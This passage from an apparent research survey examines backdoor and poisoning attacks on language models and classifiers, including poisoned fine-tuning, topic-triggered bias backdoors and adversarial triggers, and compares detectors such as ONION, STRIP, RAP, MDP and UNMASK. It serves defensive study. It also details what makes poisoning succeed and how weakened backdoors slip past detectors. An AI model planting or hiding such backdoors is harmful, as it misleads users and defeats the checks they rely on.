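On the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across models and settings. In its most effective setting, its success rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% on one. Model size had no measurable effect on vulnerability. The attacker's choices mattered much more. When each poisoned poem contained a fixed word five times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%.

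The attack was weaker on tasks that left the model less freedom. Its average success rate was 22.0% when the model expanded a short summary into a story and 12.3% when the story had to include a list of facts. Longer texts were also harder to corrupt. With a single mention in each example, the success rate fell from 33.7% for poems of 100 words to 11.4% for poems of 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues did not test classification. ProAttack suggests that poisoned examples with correct labels can also work there, but its evidence comes from much smaller models.

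The choice of clean data favours the attacker. The 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the 10 poisoned poems were the only poems in the training data and nothing contradicted the planted behaviour. The attack might well succeed less often if users also trained on their own clean examples of the same task. The experiment also cannot settle whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, the question raised by *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, because the amount of clean data stayed fixed.

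When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights, the attack's average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that full training spreads the poison's influence across too many weights, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training. The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo showed that a lower learning rate can greatly increase the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, so the comparison is not good evidence that full training is safer.

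An attacker with complete control over training cannot plant just any behaviour either. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious developer who wants a chat model to give slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The researchers attacked Llama 2 chat models with several methods, poisoning between 5% and 100% of the training data. Another model then scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1.

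The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13. Attacks that aimed for negative answers raised this to as much as 0.61. Attacks that aimed for positive answers never got it below 0.10, and some made the answers more negative. Das and colleagues think this is because the model's answers were already favourable, so the poisoned examples differed little from what it would have written. A score that starts at 0.13 also has little room to fall. Among the attacks that aimed for negative answers, backdoors tied to a topic generally worked better than those tied to particular words. A user can set off a topic backdoor by asking about the topic, without anyone adding a trigger to the question.

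## Failures that need no tampering

TrojLLM's triggers worked on most inputs even with a clean prompt, because they exploited a weakness the model already had. An attacker finds such an adversarial trigger by search, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a phrase and trains the model to respond to it. Users can therefore be exposed even if they run the official release of the model.

### Telling a weakness from a backdoor

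With either a backdoor or a weakness that arises without tampering, the model mislabels a review that contains a strange phrase but labels the same review correctly without it. Replacing a tampered base model with the official release removes the backdoor but not the weakness, because the official release has it too.

A user can test for tampering by adapting a trusted copy of the base model with the same template and examples, then giving it the inputs that failed. If the trusted copy makes the same mistakes, the phrase probably exploits a weakness. If it handles those inputs correctly, tampering is more likely, although two training runs on 32 examples can disagree by chance, so a single input proves little. Someone who has no trusted copy, or who reaches the model only through a company's interface, cannot run the test.

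Searching for a trigger does not settle whether a model has been tampered with, either. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, involved recovering triggers that the organisers had planted in language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and full access to its weights. Phrases found by search set off the planted behaviour about 99% of the time but seldom matched the real triggers, with recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) calls the other phrases unintended triggers and reports that they were hard to tell from the planted ones. The model did contain backdoors, so these phrases may have set off the planted behaviour in another way. These results do not show how often a search of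 a clean model would find equally strong phrases.

### AToP: triggers found in the public model

Xu and colleagues, who designed the BToP backdoor, also searched for triggers in untampered RoBERTa-large. In this attack, called AToP (Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning), the attacker needs only the public base model and some plain text.

The attack assumes that a phrase that makes the model worse at predicting missing words will also cause errors in a classifier that relies on those predictions. The search takes passages from Wikipedia, hides one word in each and puts a candidate phrase near the blank. It scores the phrase by the average log probability that the model assigns to the hidden words, and changes the phrase one word at a time to minimize this average. The search does not use class labels, so the attacker does not choose which wrong answer the classifier will give.

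The blank sits near the start or end of each passage, to imitate a template. One set of triggers serves both layouts. Another has separate triggers for each layout, so the attacker has to know or guess where the user's template puts the blank. Xu and colleagues tested both on the six tasks they had used for BToP, mostly with 16 examples per class. These are the average success rates:

| Triggers | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large |
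|---|---|---|
| Random phrases, 3 tokens | 12.4% | – |
| Random phrases, 5 tokens | 17.7% | – |
| One set for both layouts, 3 tokens | 29.3% | 29.8% |
| Separate sets, 3 tokens | 36.0% | 38.7% |
| One set for both layouts, 5 tokens | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| Separate sets, 5 tokens | 49.9% | 41.3% |

The best set of phrases changed 49.9% of the classifier's correct answers. Random phrases of the same length changed 17.7%, so about a third of the effect needs no search. An attack counts as successful if any of three phrases changes the answer. A spammer who can see that a message was blocked and try again gets all three attempts, but someone with only one attempt would succeed less often.

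Success rates also varied widely across templates. On AG News, the best set had a mean success rate of 43.9% and a standard deviation of 38.3 points over four templates, so it must have been weak with some templates and very strong with others. On long film reviews, the standard deviation was only 7.4 points. Templates with a few hand-written words were less vulnerable than those with only the blank and the text.

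Many of the triggers look like leftover text from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code. Xu and colleagues suggest that poor cleaning left this material in the pre-training text, and that the model learned false associations from it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on cleaner text. It is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the triggers consist of ordinary words, and the triggers found on RoBERTa-large also worked on BERT-large, which was trained on books and Wikipedia rather than crawled web pages.

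The best RoBERTa set still succeeded 41.3% of the time on BERT-large, though its success rate on long film reviews fell from 43.7% to 18.6%. Xu and colleagues call this strong transferability, but they report no random-phrase baseline for BERT, so some of the 41.3% may be a reaction to odd phrases in general.

Adversarial triggers and BToP's triggers both shift the vector that the model computes for the blank, but adversarial triggers shift it less. Further training therefore has a smaller error to correct, which may explain why adversarial triggers become less effective with more training examples while BToP's do not.

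### Is ordinary fine-tuning safer, or only harder to search?

Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on models with ordinary fine-tuning. These models predict the class from the vector of a special token that represents the whole text, so the researchers searched for phrases that moved this vector as far as possible. The five-token triggers succeeded 9.3% of the time on average, compared with 7.0% for random phrases, and ranged from 2.9% to 14.6% across tasks. The three-token triggers did slightly worse than random phrases.

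A weak search probably accounts for part of this. A prompt-based classifier uses the same word prediction that AToP attacks, so the search has a good target before the user has trained anything. With ordinary fine-tuning, the layer that turns the vector into a class does not exist when the search runs, and a large shift in the vector need not change the class. Fine-tuning then changes the vector a lot, so the search results are out of date. Xu and colleagues tried one other objective and could not find better triggers.

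Random phrases, which involve no search, changed 17.7% of the prompt-based classifiers' answers and only 7.0% of the ordinary classifiers' answers, so the search cannot be the full explanation. This is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces a steadier classifier. However, a larger training set could produce the same difference, and Xu and colleagues do not say separately how many examples the ordinary models had.

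A classifier that mostly resists phrases found in advance can still be fooled by someone who can query it. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained three models in the ordinary way on 6,920 SST-2 sentences, then attacked them with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones until the model's answer changes. Accuracy fell from 91.5–95.2% to 6.6–8.6%.

Attack success also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a defence for a search system seemed to reduce attack success far more against an attack of up to 128 steps than against a wider search of up to 512. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) likewise found that success rose smoothly as attacks used more computing power.

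A fair comparison needs the same attack on both kinds of finished classifier, and prompt-based fine-tuning does better than ordinary fine-tuning in such tests. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested RoBERTa-base against four attacks that swap or misspell words. On three datasets, prompt-based fine-tuning kept about 8 points more accuracy under attack. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 42.9% with prompts and 28.2% without. These models had full training sets, but prompts also did better in tests with small samples of AG News, the smallest with about 60 examples.

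Raman and colleagues traced the advantage of prompts to two causes. The first is that ordinary fine-tuning adds new, random parameters, and training them seems to damage what the base model has learned. When they removed the largest block of new parameters from the ordinary classifier, its BoolQ accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 37.4%. The second is that prompts have the model fill in a blank, as it did in pre-training. When they started from a model with no pre-training, prompts had no advantage.

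Some successful attacks in these tests may not be real failures. People who read a sample of the altered BoolQ texts answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% for the originals, so some of the changes had made the question harder or altered its answer. Results also depend on the attack's settings. Under TextFooler, ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had 40.2% accuracy on SST-2 in Raman and colleagues' test and 7.8% in Wang and Lin's, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

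The results on prompts are consistent if closeness to pre-training helps one kind of attack and hinders another. It lets an attacker who has only the base model find phrases that also work on the user's classifier. It also preserves more of what the model learned in pre-training, which makes the finished classifier harder to fool with substituted words. AToP is the greater concern for a user whose base model is public and whose classifier is hard to query, while direct search is the greater concern for anyone who lets strangers test messages repeatedly.

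### Few-shot classifiers against fully supervised ones

Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, asked how few-shot classifiers compare with models trained on all the labelled data. They used ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked language model with 235 million parameters, and 64 examples per class. Besides full fine-tuning, they tested four few-shot methods:

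- Classic fine-tuning is the ordinary kind, without a prompt.
- LM-BFF, the method of Gao, Fisch and Chen, uses a prompt and adds a worked example from each class to the input.
- PET, from Schick and Schütze, trains a model for each of four combinations of template and label words and combines their predictions.
- iPET extends PET with unlabelled text. Models label new examples for one another over three rounds of training.

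They tested each on six tasks: film reviews, duplicate questions, and four that involve judging how two pieces of text relate. The adversarial versions came from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered by 14 attack methods, some automatic and some human. People had checked the texts, because in some cases up to 90% of the automatic alterations were invalid.

Nookala and colleagues focused on the relative drop, the loss in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. It measures how misleading an ordinary test would be, but it favours classifiers that start out poor, since one already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Guessing would score 44.4% on average across these tasks, so the last column of the table shows the share lost after subtracting 44.4 points from both accuracies.

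| Method | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | Relative drop | Share lost above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | 69% |
| Classic few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% | 70% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 81% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% | 63% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% | 62% |

Classic few-shot fine-tuning has the smallest relative drop, but after the adjustment it does no better than full fine-tuning. Nookala and colleagues conclude that LM-BFF is less robust than full fine-tuning, citing a larger relative drop on four of the six tasks. But their accuracy figures show a larger drop on three tasks and a smaller one on the other three, and the averages differ by only 1.6 points. The difference in adversarial accuracy is much clearer, with full fine-tuning scoring higher than LM-BFF on all six tasks, by 8 points on average. Full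 fine-tuning also had the highest average adversarial accuracy of all five methods.

PET and iPET nearly matched that average with a small fraction of the labels. Nookala and colleagues attribute iPET's result to unlabelled data, because it exposes the model to more varied text, and PET's to combining several prompts. The experiment does not isolate either cause. LM-BFF also differed from PET in its worked examples and trained for 1,000 steps instead of 250. The iPET models trained on two samples of 64 examples per class, so together they may have seen twice as many labels.

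Raman and colleagues provide better evidence for using several prompts, because they changed only the number of templates. On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler rose steadily from 35.9% with one template to 42.9% with four. On AG News, it fluctuated but ended about 3 points higher. Using more templates requires more computing, since the classifier has to process each input once per template.

Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of examples for LM-BFF on two tasks. They report that the relative drop shrinks slightly with more examples, but in their figures it shrinks only for film reviews, from 39% with 16 examples per class to 33% with 256. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, it grew from 29% to 36%. Accuracy on the adversarial texts rose on both tasks, by 6.6 and 4.5 points, but all of the gain came after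 64 examples per class.

When ALBERT grew from 12 million to 235 million parameters, its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 54.1% on the adversarial film reviews and from 32.9% to 47.1% on MNLI. But the relative drop in accuracy shrank only on the film reviews.

The type of model mattered as much as its size. On the adversarial film reviews, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% and BERT-large, which is nearly as big, scored 29.9%. Nookala and colleagues think RoBERTa's pre-training may explain the difference. The benchmark could also contribute, because its texts may exploit some models' weaknesses more than others'. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that AdvGLUE's makers concentrated on models such as BERT and DeBERTa and left out larger ones. Nookala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tailored the texts to the classifiers they tested. An attacker who targeted each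 classifier directly could do more damage.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not repeat this comparison of few-shot and fully supervised training on a current model, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. However, some newer models make few mistakes when someone adds irrelevant text or changes the wording.

The closest modern counterpart to AToP is CatAttack, from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* by Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025). They searched for irrelevant sentences that made a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, fail at mathematics problems, then added three of these separately to problems for DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step. R1's error rate tripled, but only from 1.5% to 4.5%. That rate counts a problem if any of the three sentences produces an error; individually, the sentences multiplied errors by between 1.0 and 2.0. AToP changed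 about half of its classifiers' correct answers, but the tasks differ enough that the two rates are only loosely comparable.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) is closer to classification. It tests Jev, a model built to make decisions with reliable confidence scores, and finds that older kinds of edit, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding distracting sentences, barely affect it. The benchmark therefore focuses on attackers who write the description of the situation that Jev has to judge.

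Size alone does not explain such progress. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on 20,000 examples per task, then added an adversarial ending tailored to each text. For long film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest, with about 12 billion parameters, less than 20% of the time. For spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that larger models tolerated more wrongly labelled demonstrations during in-context learning, but only among models that could do the task.

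Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, compared light and heavier adaptation for sorting users' requests by subject, using models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One approach trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. The other only summarised those vectors for each class and chose the class whose summary was most similar to the new request's. Both used the same labelled data, and neither used label words. The trained classifiers were more accurate on fine distinctions, but the summaries were generally more robust when someone reworded a request to look like a different subject.

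## Detecting triggered inputs with few clean examples

A user who cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor can still check each input before acting on the label the model gives it. The check doesn't have to establish whether anyone planted the phrase that misleads the model, so it might stop adversarial triggers as well as backdoors. A detector's errors are measured by its false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs it flags, and its false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs it lets through. Moving the detection threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, and the user has only clean text with which to set it.

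### Words that do not belong

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a text less fluent. They measure fluency with perplexity, which is high when a language model (here GPT-2) finds a text surprising. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

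On SST-2 film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor in BERT from 100% to 38.1%. It missed the trigger in 24% of the triggered reviews, and in those the attack always succeeded, no matter how many other words ONION had deleted. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about one point.

Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they can without hurting accuracy on a labelled validation set. With 32 validation examples, a single extra mistake lowers accuracy by about three points, so a few-shot user cannot detect a one-point loss and has little basis for choosing the threshold.

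Xu and colleagues, who designed BToP and AToP, tried a filter that has no threshold to set, because it deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all. On hate speech and SST-2, it reduced the success rate of their adversarial triggers from 26–63% to 8–20%. In seven of the eight tests, the filtered rate was lower than the unfiltered rate for random phrases of the same length. But the BToP backdoor still succeeded 87.9% of the time on hate speech and 79.7% on SST-2. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on hate speech and 2.5 on SST-2.

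Xu and colleagues take the BToP result as a sign that backdoors are the more insidious threat, but the way they count successes probably explains part of the result. They count an attack as successful if any of six triggers changes the answer, and in a two-class task about three of the six lead to the wrong label. If the filter missed each of those three independently 41% of the time, the attack would still succeed on $1 - 0.59^3$, or about 79%, of inputs. An adversarial trigger is also three or five tokens long and may stop working when the filter deletes part of it, whereas a BToP trigger is a single token that the filter has to find.

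In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured two further weaknesses of ONION. It let through 94% to 100% of inputs whose trigger was a natural sentence, because such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity. It also did badly on offensive posts, because insults are rare words too, and deleting them makes the post look inoffensive, as the attacker wanted.

### Answers that will not move

STRIP ignores fluency and tests how firmly the model holds to its answer. To apply it to text, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, make 100 copies of the input and replace 70% of the words in each with distinctive words from other clean texts. They then average the entropy of the predictions:

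$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$. In a two-class task, a copy that the model scores 50–50 adds 1 to the sum before it is divided by $N$, and a copy scored 99–1 adds 0.08. A clean review loses most of its meaning when 70% of its words change, so the model becomes unsure. The model stays confident about a triggered review as long as the trigger remains, so STRIP flags inputs with low entropy.

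Gao and colleagues put seven trigger words into each 100-word film review, so the trigger usually survived in their tests. If any one of the seven is enough to activate the backdoor, it remains active in 92% of the copies, whereas a single trigger word would survive in only 30%. Yang and colleagues point out this weakness. When they inserted just one trigger word or sentence, STRIP let through between 1.1% and 87.9% of triggered inputs, with about 1% false rejections.

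Their own detector, RAP, disturbs the input much less. The user picks a class to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word. They then train only that word's vector until adding the word to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected class by a moderate amount, such as 0.1. A backdoor keeps that probability high, so RAP flags an input when the added word barely lowers it. RAP let through at most 1.4% of triggered reviews and 9.7% of triggered posts in the toxic-language tasks. It runs the model twice for each input, compared with 101 times for STRIP.

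STRIP and RAP both need plenty of clean text. Gao and colleagues illustrate setting STRIP's threshold with 2,000 clean inputs, where a 1% false rejection rate corresponds to the 20th-lowest entropy. RAP requires training a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large, and a few-shot user has only 16 examples of the protected class to train it on. A vector that works on those 16 texts may affect other texts quite differently.

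### MDP: how much does masking change the model's view?

Xi and colleagues introduced masking-differential prompting (MDP), a detector designed for few-shot prompts, in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*. MDP uses the few-shot examples as fixed reference points, called anchors, and checks whether a new input keeps its position relative to them when some of its words are masked.

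1. The user puts each labelled example into the template and records the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary for the blank. A two-class task gives 32 such distributions, $a_1$ to $a_{32}$.
2. For a new input, the user records the same kind of distribution, $k$, and measures how far it lies from each anchor with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:
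$$D(k \,\|\, a_j) = \sum_{v} k(v)\,\log\frac{k(v)}{a_j(v)}$$
3. The user replaces a random 20% of the input's tokens with the mask symbol and measures the 32 distances again.
4. Kendall's rank correlation compares the two lists of distances. It takes every pair of anchors, counts the pairs that stay in the same order of closeness, subtracts those that swap, and divides by the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that masking left the order unchanged.
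5. The user repeats the masking 50 times and measures how much the correlation varies from one mask to another.
6. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the user treats the input as triggered.

When a mask covers the trigger, the model's output depends on the rest of the text, and the order of the anchors changes. When the mask misses the trigger, little changes. A clean text usually has several words that support the same label, so no single mask matters as much. MDP therefore flags inputs whose results vary, while STRIP flags inputs whose results stay steady. The two criteria are compatible because STRIP works when the trigger survives in most copies, and MDP works when it survives in only some.

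The comparison with anchors is essential. When Xi and colleagues measured only how much the model's confidence in its predicted class varied, between 9.8% and 83.1% of triggered inputs got through. An optional step widens the gap between clean and triggered inputs by training the soft prompt so that clean examples give similar predictions with and without masks.

### How well MDP worked

Xi and colleagues tested the four detectors on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, using five datasets and five attacks. In every case, the attacker had used the full training set to plant the backdoor. BadNets and EP use a rare word as the trigger, and EP changes only that word's vector. LWP puts the backdoor in the model's early layers and uses combinations of rare words. AddSent uses a five-word sentence. SOS, which is unrelated to the soft-prompt attack of the same name, activates only when three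 ordinary words appear together.

MDP let through between 0% and 10.9% of triggered inputs across the 25 dataset-attack pairs and wrongly rejected at most 5.4% of clean inputs. The table gives false acceptance rates averaged over the five datasets. The first four columns of results come from classifiers with soft prompts.

| Attack | STRIP | RAP | ONION | MDP | MDP with a text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
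| BadNets | 80.2% | 45.5% | 20.7% | 4.6% | 14.0% |
| EP | 82.2% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 5.7% | 21.0% |
| LWP | 93.8% | 49.4% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| AddSent | 71.9% | 48.4% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| SOS | 77.2% | 51.6% | 55.2% | 2.5% | 22.7% (without SST-2) |

In Xi and colleagues' own figures, ONION had a lower false acceptance rate than MDP in three pairs of attack and dataset, although they say that MDP's was the lowest in every pair. Against EP on product reviews, ONION let through 4.4% of triggered inputs and MDP 9.4%, but ONION also rejected about twice as many clean reviews. On SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences), where the false rejection rates were nearly equal, ONION did better against both attacks, letting through 7.4% to MDP's 10.9% for LWP and 4.1% to 10.3% for EP.

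The results with text prompts matter more, because many few-shot users write a template in ordinary words. With these prompts, MDP's false acceptance rate reached 37.9% in the worst case. Xi and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to the optional training step, which has far fewer options when the prompt must consist of real words. ONION examines only the text, so its results with a text prompt might be similar to those in the table. If they are, ONION would accept fewer triggered inputs than MDP in 12 of the 25 pairs.

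In the comparison with older detectors, Xi and colleagues ran STRIP with 5 copies and replaced 25% of the words, whereas its designers used 100 copies and replaced 70%. They attribute STRIP's failure to scarce data, but the lighter word replacement could also explain it, because a clean review that keeps three-quarters of its words will often get the same prediction across copies, as a triggered one does. The test does not separate these two causes.

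ONION's reported results are inconsistent. Against EP on SUBJ, it made the right decision on about 95% of clean inputs and 96% of triggered ones. A detector with those error rates must have an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Xi and colleagues report 0.65. They may have counted an attack as stopped if the classifier gave a different answer after ONION deleted some words, but computed the area from the suspicion scores alone. MDP's advantage over ONION is therefore uncertain, even though MDP's error rates with soft prompts are low.

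### Why an effective trigger is hard to hide

Xi and colleagues support MDP with a theorem about a simplified version of it. The task has two classes, the input has $n$ tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the detector masks one token at a time. There is a single anchor, to which the model gives the target class with probability $p^*$. Masking an ordinary token leaves the target class with a probability of at least $\kappa^+$, which is above one half because the attack works. Masking the trigger lowers it to at most $\kappa^-$, which is below one half. According to the theorem, a triggered input can stay under a threshold $\gamma$ only if

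$$|h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)| \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma, \qquad h(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

where $h(p)$ is the KL divergence from the anchor.

The factor comes from an ordinary standard deviation. Write $D$ for the gap $h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)$. Of the $n$ possible masks, $n-1$ give the value $h(\kappa^+)$ and one gives a value lower by $D$. Measured downwards from $h(\kappa^+)$, the average is $D/n$ and the average of the squares is $D^2/n$, so

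$$\text{variance} = \frac{D^2}{n} - \frac{D^2}{n^2} = \frac{(n-1)D^2}{n^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}\,|D|$$

The input escapes if $\sigma \le \gamma$, which rearranges to the theorem.

Suppose the anchor is a negative review with $p^* = 0.1$. A triggered review scores 0.95 when the mask covers an ordinary token and 0.2 when it covers the trigger. Then $h(0.95)$ is about 1.99, $h(0.2)$ is about 0.04, and the gap is 1.95. For a 16-token review, the factor is $\sqrt{15}/16$, or 0.242, and the signal is about 0.47. For a 100-token review, the factor is 0.0995 and the signal is about 0.19. The signal is weaker in the longer review because only one mask in 100 covers the trigger, even though the trigger is just as strong.

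An attacker can weaken the signal by weakening the trigger, but even if $\kappa^+$ falls to just above one half, the signal is still 0.11 for 16 tokens and 0.05 for 100. A threshold below those values would detect any trigger that fits the assumptions and changes the answer. Xi and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between effectiveness and evasion.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) deliberately weakens the backdoor to evade detection, so that a triggered input no longer keeps the attacker's label when it is disturbed. Triggered inputs then have about the same entropy as clean ones, and STRIP cannot separate them. The attack succeeds less often, but some attackers can accept that. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of working, a spammer who tried five times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once.

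The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the signal is lowest when the probabilities are exactly $\kappa^+$ and $\kappa^-$. But $h$ measures distance from the anchor in both directions, and masking the trigger can move the probability to the other side of the anchor. With $p^* = 0.4$, for example, $h$ is about 0.08 at both 0.6 and 0.21, so a trigger that moved the probability between them would change the label and leave almost no signal. Using many anchors should make such a coincidence much less likely, but the theorem doesn't cover many anchors or rank correlation.

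The conclusion about length also depends on masking one token at a time. MDP masks 20% of the tokens, so the mask covers a single-token trigger in about a fifth of the trials, whatever the text's length. The factor becomes $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}$, or 0.4, and the signal in the example is 0.78 for both reviews. However, masking more words also disturbs clean texts more, which forces the threshold up. Length may still matter. Among the four two-class tasks in the experiments, MDP's average false acceptance rate rises from 2.2% on SST-2, where texts average 16 words, to 8.4% on SUBJ, where they average 24. But those tasks differ in other ways, and none has texts as long as a typical email.

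### Triggers longer than one word

Real triggers may be phrases, sentences or styles, and the same arithmetic helps predict how well MDP will detect them. If a mask disables the backdoor in a fraction $q$ of trials, the factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which peaks at 0.5 when $q$ is one half.

SOS is close to the ideal target for MDP because its trigger needs all three of its words, and a 20% mask covers at least one of them in 49% of trials. This may be why MDP did best against SOS, letting no triggered inputs through on two datasets. ONION did worse against SOS than against any other attack, perhaps because the trigger consists of ordinary words in a natural sentence.

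For a five-word trigger sentence, the factor depends on how many of the words the backdoor needs. If it needs all five, masking disables it in 67% of the trials and the factor is 0.47. If any one word is enough, masking disables it in 0.03% of the trials and the factor is below 0.02, too small for any threshold to detect. MDP's results on AddSent suggest that the backdoor usually needed more than one word. With text prompts, though, MDP missed trigger sentences about twice as often as it missed the rare words of BadNets.

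A style trigger is harder still to detect, because it runs through the whole text. TrojFSP uses sentence structure as its trigger, and that structure usually remains visible when a fifth of the words are masked. If every masked copy triggers the backdoor, the results do not vary, and MDP relies on that variation. Xi and colleagues tested five attacks, all of which insert words, so their results do not show whether MDP can detect style triggers. ONION fails on style because a fluent text has no odd word to delete. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a backdoor that responds to emotional style kept a success rate of 98% to 100% on AG News and TREC after ONION had cleaned the inputs.

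MDP also masks only the input, so it would not remove ProAttack's trigger, which is the template itself. Masking has a similar problem with the length-triggered backdoor from *MetaBackdoor*, because masking a token does not shorten the text. STRIP can catch that backdoor by accident. The version that *MetaBackdoor* tests adds text to each copy of an input, and when the additions reliably push the copies past the attacker's length threshold, the model's answers vary suspiciously little. But with a threshold of 90, inputs originally 25 to 34 long gave almost the same results as on a clean model.

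Xi and colleagues left testing MDP against BToP and BadPrompt for later work. BToP is the more important omission, since it survives few-shot training and gets past the word filter. MDP works best against triggers like BToP's, which are single tokens that change the model's prediction a lot, so there is reason to expect MDP to detect them. Testing MDP on BToP would also show whether it can find a backdoor that its creator planted without knowing the task.

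### Later tests and newer detectors

The survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) cautioned that MDP had worked on earlier attacks but might not stop more advanced ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a later test on a very different kind of model, which writes an answer by starting from a row of blanks and filling in several at a time. The backdoors made these models, some with 7 or 8 billion parameters, produce malicious code or other content the attacker had chosen.

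MDP did little better than guessing in 11 of the 12 groups of tests. With a threshold set on 50 clean inputs, it was right on 49% to 53% of an even mix of clean and triggered inputs in those groups, and on 71% in the other. ONION scored between 54% and 75%, and STRIP between 47% and 51%. These results show that MDP's low error rates do not carry over automatically to newer kinds of model, but not that it fails on the classifiers it was built for. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the method because the models they tested write whole answers, with no label words and no single blank.

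Their own detector, UNMASK, scored between 94% and 97% with the same 50 clean inputs. It masks each word of the input in turn and multiplies two measurements. One is influence, or how far the model's predicted answer shifts when the word disappears. The other is independence:

$$\text{independence} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives the word when it sees the rest of the input, and $m$ is the probability when everything is masked. Suppose $m$ is 0.001. A word that fits its context might have $c = 0.1$ and an independence of 0.01, while a word that the context makes less likely, with $c = 0.0001$, has an independence of 0.91. The score is high only for a word that controls the answer and does not belong, and UNMASK flags the input if any word scores above the threshold.

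Multiplying the two deals with a problem with ONION, because an unusual but harmless word has little influence on the answer. It also avoids flagging words that legitimately influence the answer, such as "terrible" in a film review. RoBERTa can also predict any masked word from its context, so a similar score should be possible for prompt-based classifiers, although Wang and colleagues did not try one.

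They also tested an attacker who knows about the method. When the attacker trained the backdoor to cause a smaller shift in the model's first predictions, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. This is an experimental example of the dilemma Xi and colleagues described, but it covers only one model and one kind of backdoor.

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model that guesses the main model's next words, a common way to speed up text generation. It flags an input as suspicious when the main model rejects unusually many guesses. Its false alarms come mostly from clean requests with short answers, which provide few guesses to average over, and a classifier that outputs a single label word would be the extreme case. *SpecGuard* also reports that the normal acceptance rate varies with the kind of request, so a threshold that suits one workload can be wrong for another. A few-shot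 user faces the same risk if the 32 examples differ from the texts that arrive later.

### Setting a threshold on 32 examples

Xi and colleagues set each threshold to allow 5% false rejections on the training set. Five per cent of 32 examples is 1.6, so the threshold has to be the highest or second-highest score among them, and one unusual review can change it a lot.

With only 32 clean examples, the user cannot set the false rejection rate precisely. Suppose the examples are a random sample of the clean texts that will arrive later, and the user flags any text that scores at least as high as the second-highest example. The expected false rejection rate is 2/33, or about 6%, but the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 1% and 14%. With 2,000 clean examples and the threshold at the 100th-highest score, that range narrows to about 4.2% to 5.8%.

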